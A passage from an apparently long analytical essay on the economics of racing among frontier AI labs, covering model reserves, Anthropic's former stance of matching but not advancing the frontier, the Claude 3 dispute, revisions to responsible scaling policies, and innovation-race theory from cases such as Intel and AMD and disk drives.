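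| Breakthroughs still needed | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 each | 0.667 | 0.667 | 50% |
| Leader 1, follower 2 | 0.378 | 0.250 | about 80% |
| Leader 1, follower 3 | 0.170 | 0.069 | about 94% |

A leader that is two breakthroughs ahead works about a quarter as hard as a lab that is level with its rival. This supports part of Gwern's view, that secure leaders can relax. But even the weakest follower in the table keeps trying, and it wins about one race in seventeen.

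Vickers also looked at firms that compete for one innovation after another. If they compete hard on price, the firm with the better technology tends to win every contest and pull further ahead. If competition is gentler, the trailing firm often has more to gain from the next innovation, and the lead changes hands. The rapid changes at the top of the AI rankings look more like the gentler case, although spillovers or luck could also explain them.

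### What rivals can see

A leader can deter a challenger only if it notices the challenger in time to respond. If the leader sees a follower's progress only after a long delay, the follower can catch up before the leader knows it has to hurry. When Fudenberg and colleagues halved this delay in their model, the gap at which a follower would still compete also halved. With no delay, any lead was enough to deter a follower.

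AI labs are closer to the long-delay case, since they may not learn how good a rival's new model is until it launches. A leader with a finished model in reserve can respond to a surprise launch within days instead of starting a training run that takes months.

The challenger also has to know about the reserve before it spends its money, which is difficult if the leader keeps its best model secret. Announcing that a stronger model exists isn't very convincing, since a leader with nothing in reserve has the same reason to announce one. A lab can offer better evidence by publishing test results or giving a few customers a preview, but competitors then learn what is possible, which makes it cheaper for them to catch up.

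Better protection against copying might make leaders more willing to reveal their progress, but not necessarily. In *Preemption Games with Private Information* (2011), Hugo Hopenhayn and Francesco Squintani studied races in which firms keep their progress secret, and found that stronger patent rights do not necessarily lead to more disclosure.

Secrecy can also weaken the leaders' restraint. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that might hold back from racing, and suppose that a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them. The longer they stay hidden, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival reacts, and the stronger its temptation to race. If two labs both keep models in reserve, neither can easily tell whether the other has a modest improvement or is preparing to pull far ahead.

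### Intel and AMD

Intel and AMD fit Gwern's description of two leaders whom nobody else can challenge. They made 95 per cent of the central processors in personal computers, and Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, note that Cyrix, Transmeta and VIA tried and failed to break into the market in the 1990s and early 2000s. But this doesn't show that saved-up improvements were the reason they failed.

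If the leaders had been holding back better chips, one might expect Intel to have slowed down further without competition from AMD. To estimate what would have happened, Goettler and Gordon built a model in which the two companies choose prices and research spending every three months, while customers decide whether to upgrade now or wait for something better. They fitted it to data on prices, chip performance, market shares and research budgets from 1993 to 2004, then removed AMD and simulated the industry again.

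Without AMD, Intel would have innovated slightly faster. Its rate would have risen by 4.2 per cent, from 0.599 to 0.624 steps per quarter, where each step makes the best chip 20 per cent faster. Average prices would have risen by about half, from $194 to $297, and consumers would have lost $12 billion a year overall.

Intel kept innovating in this simulation because it was competing with its own old chips. Processors don't wear out, and in 2004 about 82 per cent of computer purchases were replacements. To sell another chip to an existing owner, Intel had to offer something much better. Without AMD, it could also charge more for the improvement, which made the research more valuable.

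An AI lab rents out its models, so customers pay again every month even if nothing has improved. The lab therefore has less need to improve on its earlier products, and without serious competition it could more easily slow down. AI also has many new customers, and Goettler and Gordon found that their result would reverse if first-time buyers arrived fast enough. A shorter product life did not reverse it. When chips lost their value faster, innovation fell more with two companies than with one. But a chip that wears out is worth less to its buyer, which isn't true of a rented model. This finding therefore doesn't settle what would happen in AI, though the 4.2 per cent figure certainly wouldn't apply there.

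Goettler and Gordon's findings about spillovers, where one company learns from another's technology, are more useful. Intel and AMD licensed each other's technology, which helped whichever was behind. In simulations of two equally strong companies with these spillovers, the companies took turns in the lead. Without spillovers, they competed hard at first, but one eventually fell so far behind that it stopped innovating, and the winner then slowed down too. That outcome is close to what Gwern described, but it happened only when the follower couldn't learn from the leader. AI labs learn a lot from one another, so a challenger has more reason to stay in the race. A leader that wants rivals to give up has to make itself harder to learn from, and one way is to keep its best model inside the company.

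### Using the best model to build the next one

A lab can also hold back a model because it is more valuable to the lab's own researchers than to customers. Suppose the model makes research 50 per cent faster, so that a year's work takes eight months. If the lab sells the model and its rivals' researchers use it too, they all speed up and none gains on the others. If the lab keeps the model to itself, it gains four months on its rivals for every eight it works. The next model may speed up research even more.

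*Parker Whitfill's quick takes* explains why this advantage may depend on secrecy. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7 and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. If it then sells GPT-8, a fast follower can use it to build GPT-9 and overtake OpenAI without paying to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. Whitfill doubts that OpenAI could prevent this legally or technically.

People who replied to Whitfill thought that labs would use their best models internally and sell weaker or more specialized ones. A lab might also limit how much each outside customer can use. Such a limit could work if AI research takes a huge number of model runs, because a rival would need far more of them than an ordinary customer.

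A lab could also sell its model but block its use for AI research. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, accused Anthropic of something like this in June 2026. He complained in a thread, reposted by Willison (2026), that the company was using its top model for frontier research while promising to "sabotage" others who tried. Howard was describing the policy as a critic, and he objected that it would both advance the frontier and concentrate power. Competitively, such a policy would let a lab earn revenue from the model and still keep some of its research advantage.

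There is some evidence that labs benefit from models before customers get them. FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026), a think-tank post, quotes OpenAI as reporting that its programming agent Codex was accelerating research projects across the company. A chart OpenAI published later shows the median researcher's AI use rising from about $150 a day in July 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. Willison guessed that this was when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, researchers had it for at most about six weeks before customers did, because it was already out when Willison wrote this on 6 September. The rise in spending also doesn't show how much faster the research went.

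Holding a model back for research fits badly with deterrence. A held-back model can deter rivals only if they know about it, but a research advantage is safest when they don't. Also, if the lab's researchers are using most of its chips, it may not be able to serve the model to millions of customers as soon as a challenger appears.

### What holding back costs

The biggest problem with holding a model in reserve is that it loses its value. Suppose a lab has a model six months ahead of anything on sale. If its rivals keep improving at their usual pace, they will catch up with that model in six months. To keep a six-month reserve, the lab has to keep training new models as fast as its rivals do, so it saves nothing on development. Under this argument, challengers have a reason not to develop a stronger model, but leaders only have a reason not to release one.

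Meanwhile, the model earns nothing from customers. If releasing it would add $1.5 billion a month in profit, waiting four months costs $6 billion. For customers the labs would take from each other, the loss is much smaller if the other leader also has a model in reserve and would respond within a week, because the extra profit would last only that week. But if a better model would bring new customers into the market, both labs lose that business for as long as they wait.

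Using the model for research makes up for some of this lost income if the lab can keep the advantage to itself. But employees who leave take what they know with them, and somebody could steal the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a computer needs to run the model. One person who replied to Whitfill thought such a theft was likely. A rival with the weights could immediately use the model for its own research without paying to train it.

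## The view that a cautious lab should match the frontier but not advance it

A lab may also decline to overtake its rivals because it thinks AI is already advancing too fast. Releasing a model clearly better than anything else on sale would speed up that advance, because rivals would lose customers and respond by training their next models sooner and spending less time testing them. But a lab that falls far behind loses revenue and good researchers, and governments stop consulting it. People who hold this view conclude that a cautious lab should match the best released models but let other labs release better ones first.

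Anthropic is the main example of a lab with this view. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) described a trade-off. Safety research on powerful models might speed up a dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most safety-minded researchers working on models far behind the frontier. Anthropic argued that weaker models wouldn't be enough for this research because some dangers may appear only in models of nearly human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. It also argued that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will require a large model.

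According to a reader's comment on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a LessWrong forum post about the document, an Anthropic employee said more plainly that the company wanted to be near the front of the pack so that its research stayed relevant, but not at the front, because that would speed up the race. Andy Matuschak found the document unpersuasive. In his notes on it, he argued that Anthropic had left out the incentives of its own founders, funders and staff, who would all feel strong pressure to go faster, and hadn't explained how other labs would react to what it did.

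### What staying level costs, and when it calms a rival

The plan resembles Suleyman's, but it saves much less money, because a safety lab that wants to study the most capable models has to develop one itself. The lab then uses the model internally and doesn't release it until a rival has one as good.

In the two-lab example with a four-month lead, such a lab pays the full $5 billion for its model. If its rival then leaps, the lab needs perhaps a week to launch, which costs it another $0.4 billion. That is better than the $8 billion it would lose if it started catching up only after the rival's launch. But if the rival stays put, the lab has spent $5 billion and turned down the $6 billion it could have earned by going first, so it has to think the safety research and the slower race are worth that much.

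Whether a cautious lab's restraint slows its rival depends on which game the two labs are in. With a three-month lead, each lab leaps only if it fears the other will, so a lab that convincingly promises not to leap first can prevent a race. With a four-month lead, the promise has no effect because the rival gains by leaping anyway. In the Chicken case, the promise does harm because a rival that feared both labs leaping at once now knows it can leap alone.

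The promise works better if the rival knows that the cautious lab has a finished model ready to release. Like Gwern's competitive reserve, that model would make leaping ahead unprofitable in all these cases. It wouldn't stop a rival that wants to be first for another reason, such as impressing investors.

### The delay of Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In March 2023, when Anthropic had begun to offer Claude to customers, it explained that the gap between Claude and the public state of the art was now smaller, but did not say that it had closed. The reader who had talked to the employee wondered how this fitted the plan, since Claude still seemed better than anything the public could use.

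The delay soon became a textbook example. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published *Decoding Intentions* in 2023, about how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say about AI. Anyone can claim to be careful. A costly signal is a statement or action for which the sender pays a price if it doesn't follow through. CSET distinguished four kinds:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.
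- Sunk costs are paid at the start, for example by building expensive facilities for testing models.
- Instalment costs fall due later, and keep falling due, as with continued inspections.
- Reducible costs are paid at the start too, but the sender can earn them back over time, as with investment in models that are easier to understand.

CSET counted Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude as an instalment cost, because Anthropic lost revenue every month it waited and could not recover it. CSET thought the delay showed that Anthropic was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off at other companies.

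Anthropic did give something up by delaying Claude, but the delay could only work as a signal if competitors knew about it. Anthropic explained the delay only as it was ending, so the explanation can't have done much to reassure competitors in 2022. Rumours may have had the opposite effect. Some people suspected that OpenAI's staff had heard how good Claude was and released ChatGPT partly for that reason. This was a guess, and one person who made it gave it only about a 30 per cent chance. It still points to a weakness in the plan, because keeping a model in-house doesn't prevent a race if rivals respond to what a lab has developed and not just to what it has released.

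The comparison annoyed OpenAI. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, sat on OpenAI's board, and Gwern later wrote that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had used the passage as grounds for trying to remove her.

### The dispute over Claude 3

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3. The company said in its announcement that the largest version, Opus, was better than its peers on most of the common tests, and that being at the frontier of AI development was "the most effective way to steer its trajectory towards positive societal outcomes". Several people who followed the company closely were surprised, because they thought it had promised not to advance the frontier.

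One of them was Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. He had reportedly left a conversation with Dario Amodei believing that the company had a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". That wording comes from the comments on bhauth's *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a LessWrong post defending the release.

Gwern then described his own conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. His impression was that Anthropic would invest heavily and train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would sell only its second-best ones. It would wait for another company to advance the frontier and then catch up. He thought Claude 1 and Claude 2 fit this policy, since Claude 2 was still well behind GPT-4.

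Anthropic employees remembered it differently. One, who joined in 2023, had asked about the company's strategy beforehand and never got the impression that it wouldn't advance the state of the art. He said staff used to express a general attitude, not a commitment, that they should think carefully about when to release models and advance capabilities only for the sake of safety. He thought the belief that there had been a commitment was an honest misunderstanding that grew as people repeated it. Others on the forum disagreed, and one offered to bet against this explanation after talking to more of the people involved. Another said that a different Anthropic employee had confirmed that the idea was widespread in 2022. The first employee replied that it was the general attitude that had been widespread.

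Nobody produced a public promise not to push the frontier. The critic who collected Amodei's most suggestive interview remarks conceded that Amodei never said Anthropic wouldn't push it, although the remarks gave that impression. Without a recording or a document, outsiders can't tell whether Amodei made a promise, described a plan that he later changed, or spoke loosely to people who heard what they hoped to hear. A change of plan would fit the dates. Gwern's conversation took place about a month before ChatGPT appeared, and a policy of not starting a race might well have looked pointless once the race was under way.

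It was also unclear whether Claude 3 would have broken the promise. Anthropic's comparison table used the scores of the original GPT-4 from March 2023. A footnote mentioned that a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, had done better, and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on every test for which both had scores. Opus also came second on 267 word puzzles from the New York Times, scoring 27.3 points to GPT-4 Turbo's 31.0. The main evidence that Opus was ahead came from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Opus answered about half of them correctly and clearly beat the original GPT-4, but nobody had yet published a GPQA score for GPT-4 Turbo.

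However, the person who had used test scores to argue that Claude 3 hadn't advanced the frontier changed their mind after trying Opus for a day. They found it noticeably better at programming and mathematics, and decided that it had advanced the frontier at least a little. So the answer depends heavily on what counts as "meaningfully" advancing the frontier. By the standard of the two-lab example, Claude 3 was probably too small a step to count as a leap.

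The critics had a better case about Anthropic's advertising, which told customers that the company had the smartest model on the market. If rivals speed up because they fear losing customers, an advertisement can provoke them almost as much as a test score. Critics also argued that they had to hold Anthropic to its public description of the model, because otherwise an organisation could get out of nearly any commitment by disowning its marketing. Even so, most LessWrong readers who voted on the question thought that releasing Claude 3 had not made AI more dangerous, and their complaint was about honesty instead.

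Some commenters thought it was naive to have believed such a promise, since hardly any company with hundreds of employees and billions of dollars of investment could keep it. The pitch that Anthropic showed investors in 2023 didn't sound like a plan to stay level. Gwern replied that investors had accepted stranger terms from OpenAI, which advised them to think of their money as a donation. That is a good reason to think a lab could raise money despite such a promise, but not that it would keep the promise afterwards. A private assurance of this kind is easy to give, and abandoning it seems to have done Anthropic little harm. The company lost some goodwill among people who care about AI safety, but there is no sign that it lost customers.

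According to a summary, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic of not clearly admitting that its policy had changed when it released models it described as advancing the frontier. Anthropic no longer follows its 2022 policy, whatever that was. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was at the top of Artificial Analysis's index.

### Whether another good lab slows the others down

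bhauth defended Claude 3 with an argument about money. If OpenAI were the only company with the best version of a world-changing technology, it could charge what it liked, and investors would pour money into it. If several companies have comparable models, investors can't tell who will win, so they divide their money. They also expect more competition and lower profits in future. In bhauth's illustration, OpenAI gets X billion dollars if it is alone at the top, and a third of that if it isn't.

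Suppose X is 30. A single lab could then spend $30 billion on its next leap, while three labs could spend only $10 billion each, much of it on discovering the same things. If the speed of the frontier depends on the most that any one lab can spend, a good model from Anthropic slows the frontier down. This reverses the usual worry, because a cautious lab would then have a reason to come as close to the leader as possible. bhauth admitted that more competitors would make it harder for labs to agree to stop, but thought no such agreement was coming anyway.

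The argument works only if the total amount of money stays roughly fixed, and it didn't. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* reports that in November 2025 Nvidia and Microsoft announced plans to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic. Microsoft was already one of OpenAI's largest investors, so it was not choosing between the two companies. A month later Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate subcommittee that Anthropic had become the fourth-most valuable private company in the world. bhauth could reply that OpenAI would have raised even more with no serious competitor. Nobody can rule that out, but the three labs did not each raise a third of a fixed sum. Some of Anthropic's money would probably never have gone to OpenAI. Google, for instance, might have spent its share on its own models.

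bhauth did better on prices. In June 2026 Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported that Altman was considering "drastically" cutting OpenAI's prices to win back business customers from Anthropic, and thought this boded ill for both companies' plans to sell shares to the public. Competition was evidently threatening the profits of both labs.

But an extra competitor can lower every lab's profits and still speed up the race, because lower profits also weaken the replacement effect. Suppose a lab with no rival earns $3 billion a month and would earn $3.5 billion with a better model. Then an equally good competitor appears, and the lab earns only $1 billion a month but would earn $2.5 billion if it got ahead again. Its profit has fallen by two-thirds, but its gain from a leap has tripled, from $0.5 billion a month to $1.5 billion.

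### From staying level to having safeguards ready

By the time of the Claude 3 dispute, Anthropic had a written policy that dealt with the same worry differently. The first Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic adopted in September 2023, required safeguards to keep up with capabilities but did not limit how far the company could go beyond its rivals (Anthropic, 2023).

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at level 2, for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A level 3 model might substantially help somebody cause one. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to protect it well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal it. Anthropic could deploy it only if experts tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from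 it. The company would test for level 3 abilities each time the effective computing power used to train a model grew fourfold. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would pause training or delay the release.

The rules applied almost regardless of what rivals did. A footnote said that other companies' models being just as dangerous did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with AI. Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written the same year, stressed that the company was adopting these rules unilaterally.

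This was a much better promise than the one Moskovitz and Gwern remembered. It was public and fairly specific, so breaking it would hurt Anthropic. In CSET's terms, Anthropic had tied its hands. But with the right safeguards in place, the policy let Anthropic get as far ahead of everyone as it liked, which the older stance was supposed to prevent. During the Claude 3 dispute, employees pointed to the policy as the company's real position, and critics answered that nobody had told them it replaced an earlier one.

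Anthropic's exception for rivals grew over time. In October 2024 it added a footnote, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, under which it might lower its own requirements if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Its reasoning was that it would then add little to an existing danger, which is similar to an excuse it had rejected a year earlier.

OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which describes changes to its safety rules, says that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the four conditions. OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, admit publicly that it was making an adjustment, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase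 the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) confirms that the company still uses the Preparedness Framework.

### The 2026 version

In February 2026 Anthropic completely rewrote its policy, giving several reasons (Anthropic, 2026). Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, and governments had done less than it had hoped. It had managed the level 3 safeguards at reasonable cost, but the higher levels might be impossible for one company alone. For example, it cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

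Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company argues that if one developer pauses and the others don't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer can no longer do useful safety research. This is the old argument against falling behind, but Anthropic now uses it to explain why it can't promise to stop.

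The firm commitments to delay are in an appendix on competitors. If Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it has to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

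The February version set a high bar for "highly capable", which meant, roughly, a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

| | Anthropic is clearly ahead | Rivals are level or ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Staying level, as Gwern recalled it | Keep the best model in-house | Release a model that matches theirs |
| 2023 policy | Pause if safeguards aren't ready | Pause if safeguards aren't ready |
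| 2026 policy, for highly capable models | Delay until there is a strong safety case or the lead is gone | Delay only if all such rivals have strong safeguards |

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Many outsiders thought the company had broken its word. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some now considered all labs' safety commitments worthless.

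Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post, argued about whether the earlier policy had promised a pause regardless of what rivals did. The 2023 version fairly clearly did. In the new policy, Anthropic describes the old one as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", although the 2024 footnote had already weakened that commitment.

Anthropic has since softened the change a little. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. The July version adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover. But a lab is always free to pause, and it makes a commitment so that others can count on it to pause when doing so has become difficult.

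### How these clauses change the incentives

Anthropic's clause about having a lead makes a lead less valuable. If a lab has to delay its release by d months while its rivals keep working, it earns the extra profit only for the rest of the lead, and the overtaking condition becomes

G × (L − d) > C.

With a four-month lead and the usual numbers, a one-month delay cuts the gain from $6 billion to $4.5 billion, which is less than the $5 billion the leap costs. The condition for keeping up doesn't change, because the clause doesn't apply to a lab that is behind. So Anthropic has less reason to go first but just as much reason to keep up, which is roughly what the old stance recommended. A lab can avoid the delay by having its safety case ready on time, which gives it a reason to start the safety work early.

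This works only if the clause applies, which may be rare. Because the rankings change so fast and rivals' unreleased models are hidden, Anthropic will find it hard to get clear evidence that nobody else is close. Anthropic also judges the evidence itself and loses money with every month of delay, so it would welcome a reason to carry on. A rumour about a rival's progress, or just a rival's boast, could release it from the commitment.

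The clause about careful competitors is more promising in principle, because it rewards other labs for being careful. A lab that can prove its model is safe helps to oblige Anthropic to do the same, so that lab has less reason to worry that caution will put it at a disadvantage. But all the relevant competitors have to qualify, so one careless lab is enough to free Anthropic from this commitment. If there are four competitors, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of making a strong safety case, the chance that all four do is only about 41 per cent.

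OpenAI's clause, by contrast, applies only if a rival releases a dangerous system, not merely develops one, so OpenAI can't invoke it because of a rumour. Suppose every lab tests its models for eight weeks before release, and one cuts this to two. If OpenAI had promised to keep to eight whatever happened, the careless lab would gain six weeks on it. Under the clause, OpenAI could cut its own testing to three weeks, which would still be more protective than its rival and would reduce the rival's advantage to one week. A lab that expects this response has less to gain from cutting its testing.

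If it does so anyway, both labs end up testing for two or three weeks instead of eight. The condition that OpenAI must not meaningfully increase the overall risk may not prevent this, because once one dangerous system is on the market, a second may seem to add little. Each lab that follows can correctly make the same argument, even though together they add a great deal of risk. In a 2023 footnote, Anthropic gave this "race to the bottom" as its reason for leaving other companies' models out of the comparison.

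## The view that competition forces labs to move ahead

The cost of training can also be a reason to hurry. In June 2026 Dean Ball, a policy writer who had helped draft the American government's AI Action Plan, argued that a lab earns back a significant part of a model's cost in the few months after its release, before rivals catch up and profit margins shrink. He wrote that "every week of delay is eating into the narrow window" for recovering the money (reposted in Willison, 2026).

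Ball was objecting to a government restriction. On 12 June the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department cited a possible way around the models' safeguards against hacking, as Graylin and Rosenwasser explain in Lawfare. Evans (2026) reports in *28 June 2026* that the government then let Anthropic serve about 100 named American companies and agencies, and that OpenAI's newest models faced the same limits. Ball replied that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve 100 customers. He had a stake in this, since he announced that month, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, that he was joining the company.

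### What a late release costs

In the two-lab example, the leading lab earns an extra $1.5 billion a month, or about $350 million a week. Suppose it expects a four-month lead but releases its finished model a month late. If its rival is already training an equally good model and finishes on schedule, the lead lasts only three months and the lab loses $1.5 billion. But if the rival can't catch up without studying the released model, the delay postpones the lead without shortening it, and the lab loses much less.

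Ball's argument assumes the first case. This is probably closer to the truth for the leading labs, because they start their next models long before they see what a rival releases. The argument applies less well to labs that depend on distillation. A restriction that delays every American lab equally wouldn't change who is ahead among them, but it would give foreign labs time to catch up with all of them.

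Falling prices also give labs a reason not to delay releasing a model. Roodman (2026) found in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023. A lab that delays a release by three months therefore enters a market where the same performance costs only a little more than half as much.

### Money already spent and money still to be spent

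A short window is a reason to release a finished model quickly, since the lab has already paid for it, but also a reason not to spend money on the next one. Ball's argument is therefore much better at explaining why labs release models quickly than why they develop new ones.

However, some of a lab's costs fall between these two cases. As Amodei explained, labs reserve data centres a year or two before they need them. Suppose $4 billion of a leap's $5 billion cost is for chips that the lab has to pay for whether or not it trains a new model. The leap then costs only $1 billion more, so even a six-week lead, which brings in $2.25 billion, is worth having. Labs have to commit so much money so early that stopping later saves them very little, and this may be the best reason to think that expensive training speeds them up.

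The cost of training a new model depends on what else the lab could do with the chips. If it has more customers than it can serve, it loses revenue by using the chips for training. If demand has fallen short and the chips are idle, training costs almost nothing extra. So a lab that has bought too many chips, but can still pay its staff and electricity bills, may have a stronger reason to move ahead than a lab whose business is booming.

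### Whether leaders or challengers try harder

In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery explained why a leader might pay more than a challenger for the next innovation. In their model, a monopolist and a newcomer compete for the patent on a new technology, which goes to whichever spends more on research. Suppose the monopolist earns $10 billion while it is alone in the market. If the newcomer gets the patent, it earns $5 billion and the former monopolist earns $3 billion. The monopolist would therefore spend up to $7 billion to keep the newcomer out, which is more than the $5 billion the newcomer could gain.

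The newcomer will spend up to $5 billion on the patent to enter the market. The monopolist will spend up to $7 billion to keep it out, so the monopolist gets the patent. The monopolist will spend more because competition would shrink the two companies' total profit from $10 billion to $8 billion. Buying the patent would be worthwhile even if the monopolist never used the technology.

In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, Gilbert (2006) lists the assumptions behind this result. The biggest spender must be almost certain to win, the patent must give perfect protection, newcomers must have no other way into the market, and the monopolist must start with no competition. The AI industry meets none of these fully. Spending more on training usually produces a better model, but it doesn't guarantee the best one, and no lab can patent a level of capability. The market also has several leaders. If one of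 them paid to keep a newcomer out, the others would share the benefit, so each would prefer another to pay.

Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, modeled success as uncertain and got the opposite result, with the established firm investing less than its challenger because of Arrow's replacement effect. If a leader knew that a challenger would otherwise succeed today and make the leader's product worthless, the leader would gain as much as the challenger by succeeding first. But the challenger may take a long time or fail, and the leader keeps its current profits unless and until the challenger succeeds, so succeeding early adds less to the leader's income than to the challenger's.

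AI labs meet Reinganum's first condition, since nobody knows in advance which research will work. They only partly meet the second, that the new product makes the old one obsolete, because older models continue to sell at lower prices. This matters because, as Gilbert notes, when the old technology remains a close substitute, a monopolist may invest more than twice as much as a newcomer even though success is uncertain.

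The leader's caution can also disappear if it commits to a research budget before its challengers choose theirs and anyone can enter the race, as Etro assumes in *Innovation by Leaders*. Newcomers then keep joining until the next one would expect to make no profit. If the leader does less research, more newcomers enter, and its old product becomes obsolete about as soon as it would have anyway. The leader can't protect its current profits by going slowly, so it has more reason to invest than any outsider. AI labs can commit themselves by signing long contracts for data centres, but very few companies can afford to enter the race.

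Frequent changes of lead do not settle whether leaders are holding back, because when there are many challengers, one of them will often win even if each tries less hard than the leader. In Gilbert's example, a leader that invests twice as much as each of eight challengers has only a 20 per cent chance of making the next discovery. The rapid changes at the top of the AI rankings are therefore compatible with leaders who are trying very hard.

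### Evidence from disk drives

Disk drive makers are a useful test because they raced for decades to improve the same kind of product. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that companies trailing the leader innovated more, as Reinganum's work predicts. He controlled for differences in technological opportunity and access to money. The pattern was weaker when there were many entrants or when companies made drives for use in their own products.

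AI labs resemble the companies for which Lerner found the stronger pattern, since they are few and mostly sell to outsiders. Google also behaves like a company under pressure, even though it uses Gemini throughout its own products and doesn't depend on selling access to it. In October 2026 it announced Gemini 4 Carbon only two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon, and Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *AI #192* that nobody could use the new model yet. Announcing a model early is an easy way to persuade customers not to leave for a rival.

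Lerner showed that trailing companies innovated more, but the leaders could have had several reasons for being slower. Igami (2013), in *Estimating the Innovator’s Dilemma*, tried to separate these reasons with a model fitted to data on disk drive makers from 1981 to 1998. Established companies had lower costs and strong motives to innovate before newcomers did. They held back mainly because new drives would take sales from their old ones, which explained at least 51 per cent of the gap in timing between them and the newcomers.

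A leading AI lab has less to protect, because a rival's next model will probably take its current sales within months anyway. The disk drive evidence therefore better explains why challengers such as Meta and SpaceXAI keep competing than how OpenAI or Anthropic behaves when it briefly leads.

### When rivals are level

The economic theory that best fits the leading labs is about firms that are nearly level. In *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (2001), Philippe Aghion and colleagues studied industries with two companies, in which a company that falls behind must catch up before it can take the lead. If level companies compete hard, neither makes much profit, so each has a lot to gain by getting ahead and escaping the competition.

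In the two-lab example, suppose a lab earns $3 billion a month when it is ahead and nothing when it is behind. When the labs are level, their earnings depend on how hard they compete. A lead lasts four months, a leap costs $5 billion, and a follower pays 40 per cent of that.

| Monthly profit when level | Gain from getting ahead (G) | Loss from falling behind (B) | What the labs do |
|---|---|---|---|
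| $2.0 billion | $1.0 billion | $2.0 billion | Each leaps only if it expects the other to |
| $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | Both leap |
| $0.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion | One leaps and the other waits |

When competition is weak, evenly matched labs are comfortable enough that neither has a reason to start a race, although fear could still push them into one. Stronger competition makes both try to move ahead. When competition is stronger still, a lab gains a great deal by leading, but a lab that is behind has little reason to catch up, because drawing level would earn it only $0.5 billion a month.

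*Competition and Innovation* (2005), by Aghion and a different group of colleagues, found a similar pattern in patents by British companies between 1973 and 1994. Innovation, measured by patents weighted by how often later inventors cited them, rose with competition up to a point and then fell. The paper's explanation is that more competition spurs companies that are level with their rivals but discourages those that have fallen behind.

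In a laboratory experiment, people also tried hardest, on average, when they were tied. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, paired participants at random in a simulated race and gave some of them a head start. Unlike AI labs, the participants always knew exactly how far ahead or behind they were.

The leading labs clearly meet the main condition, that rivals are close together. But a lab that is behind can skip a level and pass the leader instead of advancing one step at a time. In every row of the table, going directly from behind to ahead is worth $3 billion a month. Tough competition therefore discourages trailing labs less than it discourages trailing firms in Aghion's model, provided the labs can pay for the bigger jump.

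### Whether a lead can grow by itself

So far, a lab that takes the lead has kept it for only a few months. If better models speed up the research that produces the next ones, a lead might grow instead, and would then be worth far more than the profit from its first few months.

Anthropic made this argument to investors in 2023, when it was trying to raise $300 million. TechCrunch obtained the pitch, and AIwire (2023) quoted Anthropic's prediction that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Anthropic also expected these models to start automating large parts of the economy.

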